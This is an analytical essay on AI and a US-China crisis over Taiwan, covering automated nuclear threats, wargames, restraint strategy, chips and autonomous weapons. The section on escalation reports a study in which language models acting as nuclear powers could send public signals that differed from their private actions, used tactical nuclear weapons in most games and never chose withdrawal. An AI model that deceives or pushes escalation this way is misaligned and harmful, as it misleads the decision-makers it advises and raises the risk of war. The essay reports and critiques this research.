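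Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested reactions to automated nuclear threats among British members of Parliament and the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that a computer would launch the attack automatically, while others read that humans would remain in control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report results from more than 100 members of Parliament and more than 1,000 citizens. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. It made the politicians 9 percentage points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. The researchers call the effects modest and the results somewhat inconsistent.

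Survey respondents were told that the automated system existed, but in a real crisis Washington would have to find out for itself. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that governments are unlikely to share the source code of such a system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation frightens rivals, governments also have a reason to claim it when they have automated nothing. Spies, intercepted messages and public statements by leaders could make the claim more believable, but none would prove it.

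Even with good intelligence that China had automated some decisions, Washington would not know whether a person or a machine had made a particular one. If a machine fired a warning shot, it would probably fire at the next escort too, and diplomats could not persuade it to stop. If an admiral ordered the shot, there might be room to negotiate. Washington could send another ship to test the admiral's resolve, only to have a machine fire on it. It could also mistake an admiral's order for a machine's decision, conclude that talking was useless and strike first.

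A threat must also offer safety to those who comply with it. Johnson notes that a fully automated launch system would be exposed to cyberattacks, false data and deception by third parties, so it might fire when nobody had crossed the line. The more likely that seemed, the less Washington would gain by staying away. Johnson does mention one way automation might help. If neither leader fully controls the danger, the crisis becomes less of a contest of wills, and a leader may lose less prestige by stepping back.

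China may never create such a system, at least for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

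This is a strong objection to the idea of an automated nuclear launch, but the Taiwan scenario does not depend on one. China could automate its patrol boats or air defenses and keep its missiles under human control. Washington could also overestimate how much China had automated. AI Frontiers considers such misperception a more realistic danger than a machine starting a nuclear war, a view close to that of Chivvis and Kavanagh.

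### Crisis games with an unknown rival

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* gives a more optimistic account, based on two tabletop exercises held in 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, played Green State, which had to defend a small ally against Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple State had AI but not how much it had or how it used it. Both groups faced the same moves by Purple State, which escalated over three rounds from a territorial dispute to large conventional strikes.

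CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in their overall crisis strategy, in the parts of the enemy's military network they chose to attack, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Both groups combined diplomacy with military and economic pressure. The group that lacked information about Purple State's AI made more diplomatic approaches in the first round, to reduce its uncertainty. CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it.

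The design cannot support such a broad conclusion. Purple State had AI in both groups, so the games could not show whether the crisis would have been calmer if the rival had lacked AI. With only about 15 players in each group, they could also have missed a fairly large effect. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players and a wider range of AI capabilities, including no AI.

In the last round, the players who did not know the extent of Purple State's AI chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response, which supports Chivvis and Kavanagh's view. These players argued that a stronger blow would make up for what they did not know and prevent something worse. The better-informed group chose limited strikes that left Purple State a way out. Purple State's strikes were deliberate, so the uninformed players hit harder because they were uncertain about its AI, not because they had mistaken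 a malfunction for an attack.

The players also worried about the opposite mistake, that AI would misinterpret human actions. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to watch Purple State. Some feared that Purple State's automated warning systems would classify this as preparation for war. Others thought that software trained on past deployments would classify this one as routine, because wars are rare. In the Taiwan scenario, an American attempt to find out what China's AI was doing could itself look threatening.

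### AI models that recommend escalation

An AI system can also raise the risk of war by recommending escalation to its own side, even if no one misreads it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, put three language models in charge of rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

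On every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint but attack. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and that threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 percent. Payne found that the models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose accommodation or withdrawal. Deadlines greatly changed the models' behavior. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games, in which it often seemed passive, but won 75 percent of those with a time limit and was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid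 defeat. A government that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines might therefore be surprised by its advice in a blockade, when supplies are running out.

Payne also built in accidents, in which the game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one and only the side that had suffered the accident knew. This is very close to the malfunction that Chivvis and Kavanagh describe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique of the study, points out that these accidents led to all-out nuclear war more often than the models' own choices did, which complicates the results.

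Panda and Reddie praise the design but think many readers have drawn the wrong lesson from it. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, and that a game between language models produces data only about language models. They attribute the escalation to what the models learned from, which was published writing on nuclear strategy, most of it about threats and resolve, and official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been published about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game with AI players and argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

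The objection rules out using Payne's figures to predict how presidents would behave. It has less force against using them to predict what an AI adviser might recommend, because then the model's behavior is what matters. Even so, Payne's models acted as heads of state with nobody to overrule them, and every game ended with a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. A comparison with people would be more useful, and Payne cites one in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

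The two dangers could also occur together. If Chinese officers followed an AI system's advice to fire a warning shot, Washington might see a considered show of resolve by Beijing. The officers would have chosen to fire, but the shot would be weaker evidence of China's intentions than American officials thought.

### Norms and talks with China

To reduce these risks, Chivvis and Kavanagh propose "a set of norms and acceptable uses," similar to arms control, for the development and military use of AI. They say China would have to take part, and they hope the rules would remove some of the uncertainty that leads to misperception. They acknowledge that the parties would need principles they could all accept and a way to check compliance. Agreement would be harder because commercial firms, rather than governments, lead in AI and the technology changes quickly.

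Verification is the hardest of these problems. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether an officer or a computer program controls their launch, and a government could change the arrangement overnight. Schwartz and Horowitz favor a binding ban on automated nuclear launch even though they think compliance may be impossible to verify. They argue that a formal public promise would give cheating more serious consequences, especially if each country also wrote it into its own law. That might discourage a government from automating its weapons in peacetime, but it would do less to reassure Washington during a blockade, when U.S. officials would have the most reason to suspect that China had broken the promise.

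The other obstacles depend on what the rules cover. Limits on how capable an AI model may be would need the cooperation of private developers and would soon be out of date. A rule that a person must approve any attack would bind the armed forces, whoever made their software, and would not need rewriting each time a better model appeared. Chivvis and Kavanagh want norms for both development and use, but norms for use look much more achievable.

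Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes something narrower, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent clashes between their navies. A version for AI-enabled systems could build on the existing US-China dialogue about maritime incidents. It would suit the case of the patrol boat well, since the two navies might agree on how far automated vessels must keep from other ships and whom to call when one malfunctions. A country that had attacked on purpose could also call and blame the software, so a call alone would not prove that the incident was an accident. But officers who had already dealt with each other over minor incidents could better judge the explanation.

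Official progress has been limited. The United States and China held preliminary talks on AI safety and governance in May 2024. Late that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, this was easy to agree on because neither would have considered giving AI that authority anyway. A US defense law for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding with Beijing as informal and called for a legally binding agreement that included more nuclear powers.

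Unofficial contacts go back further. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which members of both delegations wrote together. Participants in such meetings can work out what each side means by terms like "human control," but they cannot commit their governments. The understanding between Biden and Xi covers only nuclear weapons, so it would not stop either country from letting software decide when a patrol boat or an air-defense battery off Taiwan opens fire.

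## Military restraint and competition in AI

Training and norms might make a crisis over Taiwan less dangerous for the United States, but since leaving Carnegie, Kavanagh has mostly argued for staying out of one. Her position rests on restraint, a grand strategy that defines US vital interests narrowly and uses military force and foreign commitments sparingly. Its supporters argue that because the United States has oceans on two sides, weak neighbors to the north and south, and nuclear weapons to deter an attack, large forces abroad add little to its safety and can draw it into other countries' wars.

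In *Aligning Global Military Posture with U.S. Interests* (2025), Kavanagh and Dan Caldwell, a former Pentagon adviser, argue that the United States should stop China from dominating Asia without trying to dominate the region itself. They would cut US forces there by about 22,000, move others away from the Chinese coast and bring home the 500 American military trainers on Taiwan. They think Japan, and probably the Philippines, must stay outside China's orbit, but that Taiwan is too small to change the balance of power much.

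### From ambiguity to nonintervention

Kavanagh at first wanted to keep the US policy of strategic ambiguity, under which Washington does not say whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. *The Taiwan Fixation*, which Kavanagh published with Stephen Wertheim in February 2025, proposed a "third option" between waging a world war and watching Taiwan fall. The United States would help Taiwan build its own defense and would assist from a distance. A president could then keep American forces out of the war unless China attacked US bases or ships.

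A critic accused Kavanagh and Wertheim of wanting to abandon Taiwan openly. In *Kavanagh and Wertheim respond* (2025), they answered that announcing such a policy "would be a mistake." They wanted the Pentagon to plan privately, over a decade, to send arms but not troops. Public ambiguity would continue to discourage Beijing from attacking and Taipei from pursuing independence. That September, in *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?*, Kavanagh (2025) reported a survey in which experts disagreed substantially about how the United States should and would respond to a conflict.

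By March 2026, Kavanagh no longer supported ambiguity about whether the United States would defend Taiwan. In *A strategy for staying out*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, she called for an explicit policy of nonintervention. The United States would state that it would not send forces to fight for Taiwan, though it might offer intelligence and logistics support if it could do so without joining the war. Most of her reasons, such as China's military buildup, already applied in 2025, so her shift reflected a change in judgment more than a change in circumstances.

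The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. The Quincy Institute brief *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity*, which Kavanagh cites, recommends a period of preparation before Washington ends ambiguity. Kavanagh also sees advantages in a gradual change, but she worries that the United States could be drawn into a war during the transition. If there is no time for one, she would move American forces first and announce the policy later. To the public, this would look for a while much like the private planning of 2025.

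In September, Kavanagh (2026) went further in *A Second Island Chain Strategy for Asia*. She proposed ending the mutual defense alliances with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines and negotiating narrower partnerships in their place. The remaining US forces would concentrate around Guam, Palau and other Pacific islands far from China's coast. Six months earlier, she had wanted to put more ships and aircraft in northern Japan and reassure Japan about the alliance.

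*Cross-Strait crossroads*, by Hass, Blanchette and colleagues, reports an earlier objection from the workshops behind the Brookings papers that if Taiwan is not worth a war with a nuclear-armed China, the same reasoning could apply to Japan or the Philippines. Kavanagh's September paper largely accepts that extension. It is clear about where the United States should draw its new line, but it makes the objection harder to dismiss.

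### The case for staying out

Kavanagh argues that a war over Taiwan would probably kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side. The United States and China could each lose dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft, and the world economy could lose tens of trillions of dollars. The war could also turn nuclear, even if the United States was winning. She believes that only a vital interest could justify such a risk, and that Taiwan is not a vital interest.

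The claim about vital interests is the most disputed. *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan* (Templeman, 2026) lists geography, symbolism, economics and politics as the reasons US governments have given for supporting the island. Kavanagh thinks Taiwan's location has modest military value. China could base submarines on the island's deep-water east coast and put missiles and radars in the mountains, but she expects Chinese submarines to become harder to find anyway and Chinese satellites to do most of the targeting. She acknowledges that such debates are hard to settle in the abstract.

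Defenders of a US commitment to Taiwan mostly accept Kavanagh's estimate of the costs, but argue that the commitment keeps the war from starting. In Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, Matthew Turpin, who advises Palantir, calls for a clearer US position now that China is a hostile rival. At a March panel recorded in Brookings' *Cross-Strait Crossroads* (2026), he compared Kavanagh's policy with the winter of 2021–22, when Washington made clear that it would not fight in Ukraine and Russia invaded. Kavanagh replied that Washington had made that statement to stay out of the war, not to deter Russia. She added that a firm promise to defend Taiwan could also provoke an attack, since China might prefer to strike while American forces were occupied in the Middle East.

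The two sides are partly arguing about different risks. Suppose that under ambiguity China has a 5 percent chance of attacking Taiwan in the next decade, and the United States has a 60 percent chance of joining the war if it does. The chance of a war between them is then 3 percent. If nonintervention doubled the chance of an attack to 10 percent but cut the chance of US involvement to 10 percent, the chance of a US-China war would fall to 1 percent. Turpin could therefore be right that nonintervention would make Beijing more likely to attack, even if Kavanagh is right that it would reduce the danger to Americans. The people of Taiwan would be worse off, and Kavanagh accepts that China might take the island by force.

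A better reply to Kavanagh concerns what would happen after Taiwan fell. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told the panel that most countries in the region would accommodate China, that Japan and South Korea might build nuclear weapons, and that a successful war would give China's generals more influence over later decisions. Kavanagh expects Japan and South Korea to arm themselves against China instead, which she thinks would ease the burden on the United States. But she also called Japan the "linchpin" of the regional balance, and her later proposal to end the alliance with Japan depends heavily on Japanese resolve.

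Taiwan's resolve is also in doubt. Kavanagh hopes that losing American military backing would force Taiwan to face its situation and perhaps spend more on defense. According to Hass and colleagues, polls consistently show that public support for such spending, and for armed resistance, depends on the belief that the United States would intervene. American withdrawal might therefore weaken the defenses her plan would leave to Taiwan.

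### Chips

Military restraint affects AI most directly through semiconductors. Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Glaser, and AI companies need such chips to train and run their largest models. Kavanagh concedes that losing access to these chips would be seriously damaging, more so than any military loss from unification.

Even so, she does not think the chips are worth a war. China also depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest chipmaker, so Beijing has a reason to wait, because a war would probably destroy TSMC's factories. If the factories were lost, Kavanagh expects the United States to recover faster than China, because American firms own the design software and much of the intellectual property. The United States would still need more capacity for manufacturing and for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon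 into usable components. She cites industry estimates that it should be able to produce about 30 percent of the most advanced chips by 2032.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, published that figure in May 2024, and demand has changed enormously since then. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen note in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* that in 2025 Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion. Such spending has grown steeply in 2026. A share of world production is also a poor measure of a shortage at home. If American firms bought 60 percent of the world's advanced chips, American factories making 30 percent would cover half their needs.

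US factories may not meet the forecast either. Lonergan and Jensen, who also favor restraint, write that firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany have expertise that the United States cannot easily bring home. Glaser called the Trump administration's goal of moving 40 percent of Taiwan's advanced production to the United States "very challenging." Kavanagh admitted on the same panel that the country "hasn't done that well on it so far," but was confident it could succeed with enough money and effort. Neither gave a figure for current US output, which would have made the forecast easier to judge.

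The evidence on China supports her more strongly. Bresnick (2026) reports in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Huawei expected to make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips that year, which would equal less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produced. Chinese chipmakers still lack the most advanced manufacturing tools, and leading Chinese companies use American-designed chips in data centers abroad. China would therefore struggle to replace what it lost. But Beijing has told data centers in China to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, so TSMC may become a weaker reason for it to wait.

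Even if American firms recovered faster, they could lose more at first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American firms use 100 units of advanced chips a year, 80 of them from Taiwan, while Chinese firms use 10, 5 of them from Taiwan. If Taiwan's factories were destroyed, American firms would have 20 units left and Chinese firms 5, so the American advantage would shrink from ten to one to four to one. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about catching up in AI might accept China's loss for that gain, at least until American factories recovered. Export controls could therefore weaken the protection that Kavanagh describes, because the fewer advanced chips China can get, the less it loses if Taiwan stops making them.

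She also proposes stockpiling older chips as a "good enough" substitute during a temporary shortage. Bresnick notes that several military applications, particularly in computer vision, do not need the most advanced chips, so a drone that recognizes ships could probably use older ones. Older chips would be much less useful to a company training a leading language model.

The timing is also awkward, because most of the military changes in Kavanagh's September plan would be complete by 2030, two years before the date of the chip forecast. She recognizes the problem and wants to delay any conflict through diplomacy and economic pressure. She also warns that China might one day gain enough influence over Japan and South Korea to cut off their semiconductor cooperation with the United States. She thinks this would be very hard, but ending the US alliances with both countries could make it easier.

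### Her remarks on export controls and autonomy

Kavanagh has said little directly about military AI since the 2024 article. In December of that year, Nikkei Asia's *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024) quoted her on the new controls. She thought they were aimed at AI that could help China process information quickly, respond faster on the battlefield or take shortcuts in developing and targeting new weapons. The main target, she said, was "probably capabilities that would be ready in 2035." She thought the controls would not stop technology already on track for 2027, the year by which US intelligence agencies believe Xi Jinping wants the Chinese military ready for an operation against Taiwan.

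Bresnick similarly calls export controls a delaying tactic. He found clear evidence that the Chinese military seeks American chips and wants AI to help commanders make operational and strategic decisions, partly to make up for inexperienced officers. The Trump administration has since relaxed some controls. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that selling China chips "two versions behind" would make it less eager to build its own industry, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Bresnick disagrees, because Beijing is subsidizing Chinese chipmakers regardless.

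Kavanagh's Brookings paper suggests offering China "access to U.S. technologies," among other incentives, to support a peaceful approach to unification. She does not mention chips there, but if the offer included them, Washington would give up some of the delay she described to Nikkei Asia in exchange for a lower risk of war. A supporter of restraint could defend that bargain, but it would help China develop the military AI that the controls were meant to slow.

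Her other remarks appeared in TIME's *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026). She called the use of such machines "a slippery slope" and said the appeal of taking humans out of the loop was "extremely high." She worried that neither side in a conflict could see what the other was doing. She also said, "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war."

The magazine's reporter, not Kavanagh, applied this idea to Taiwan. In the reporter's example, sending an unmanned submersible against a Chinese blockade would feel less confrontational than sending a warship, and so would China's decision to sink it. Each side might therefore take a step it would avoid if sailors' lives were at stake.

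### Uncrewed vessels and autonomous weapons

That same month, Kavanagh's Brookings paper recommended placing more uncrewed aircraft and vessels in the Pacific and described a stronger Taiwanese defense that included millions of drones. This is hard to reconcile with her remark about the human cost of war, and the paper does not address the tension.

A weapon without a crew may still have a human operator. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Kahn argue that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not simply whether it is autonomous. Kavanagh can therefore consistently support remotely piloted drones and oppose machines that choose their own targets. But her point about casualties applies to both kinds of weapon, because a president who sends an uncrewed ship risks no sailors, whether an officer or a computer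 steers it.

Uncrewed ships may also help keep the United States out of a war. Kavanagh worries that American deaths on Taiwan would create pressure to fight. The loss of a drone would create much less, so a president could be more willing to send one and less likely to retaliate if China destroyed it. The problem is smaller for Taiwan, since an invasion would threaten its people however many drones it had. Taiwan may still struggle to use drones well. *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026) reports that its military is only beginning to adopt AI.

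Those who want the United States to defend Taiwan often see autonomy as essential. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* calls fully autonomous weapons "necessary" for that purpose. Chinese jamming could cut the link between a drone and its operator, but an autonomous drone could finish its mission without that link. Such weapons could also be cheap enough to lose in large numbers, which matters because wargames suggest that the United States could run out of long-range munitions within a week. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the US arsenal can no longer deter an attack on Taiwan and that the United States should mass-produce precision weapons.

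The Belfer report's argument is much stronger for an invasion than for the blockade in the 2024 exercise. The report, written around the end of 2024, considered a blockade China's most likely strategy, but expected officials to avoid using fully autonomous weapons against one, except for tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines. Its estimate that these weapons were at least five years from being ready also weakens its case, as does its warning of an arms race that could favor China, which makes drones more cheaply.

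Washington nevertheless plans to spend heavily. At the May hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon's request would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in 2027. That would be a more than 240-fold increase if Congress appropriates the money. Ernst doubted that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons could keep up, and Michael agreed that it "absolutely needs updating." Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems in July. Money and new management may not be enough. Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks in the military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his main case.

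### Restraint as a strategy for AI

Lonergan and Jensen present restraint as a strategy for competing in AI, which Kavanagh does not. They argue that AI will change economic power above all, and restraint already favors investment at home over military commitments abroad. It also puts less emphasis on staying ahead of every rival. On this view, a Chinese lead in AI matters only if it grows large enough to threaten the security of the United States itself. Washington could therefore put more effort into data centers, energy and access to foreign suppliers, and less into holding China back.

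They also hope that machines will replace some soldiers, allowing a smaller military and a lower defense budget. The $55 billion request suggests that the Pentagon may instead buy the machines and keep most of its commitments. Kavanagh's remark to TIME points to another difficulty, which is that if fewer American deaths made war easier to start, AI could make restraint harder to maintain even while making it cheaper to adopt.

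Lonergan and Jensen's least certain claim is that the United States could safely tolerate a strong Chinese position in AI. Nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion, but they are less useful against cyberattacks or economic pressure. Lonergan and Jensen also want good relations with the countries that make chips and other parts of the AI supply chain. Kavanagh would keep trading with those countries but end several of their alliances with the United States, so the two versions of restraint may be hard to reconcile.

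### A blockade without an American promise to fight

The 2024 exercise by Chivvis and Kavanagh assumed that a president might send forces to help Taiwan. If the United States had firmly ruled that out, most of the imagined crisis would disappear. The president's advisers would not need to ask an AI system whether to break the blockade, and a misreading of China's automated forces would be less likely to start a war with the United States. Kavanagh has not presented nonintervention as a remedy for the dangers of AI, so this link between her two bodies of work is an inference.

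The policy would not remove every danger either. Her Brookings paper recommends that the United States and Japan plan together to protect commercial shipping during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. American ships could still meet Chinese patrol boats, some of them perhaps controlled by software. Washington might also share intelligence with Taiwan, which Beijing could treat as taking part in the war.

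A president could also abandon the promise. In 2025 Kavanagh and Wertheim wrote that political pressure could push even a reluctant president to intervene, and a forged video of Taiwan's president being arrested could add to that pressure. Moving US forces out of range would make a reversal slower and harder, which is one reason the troop movements matter more to her plan than the announcement.
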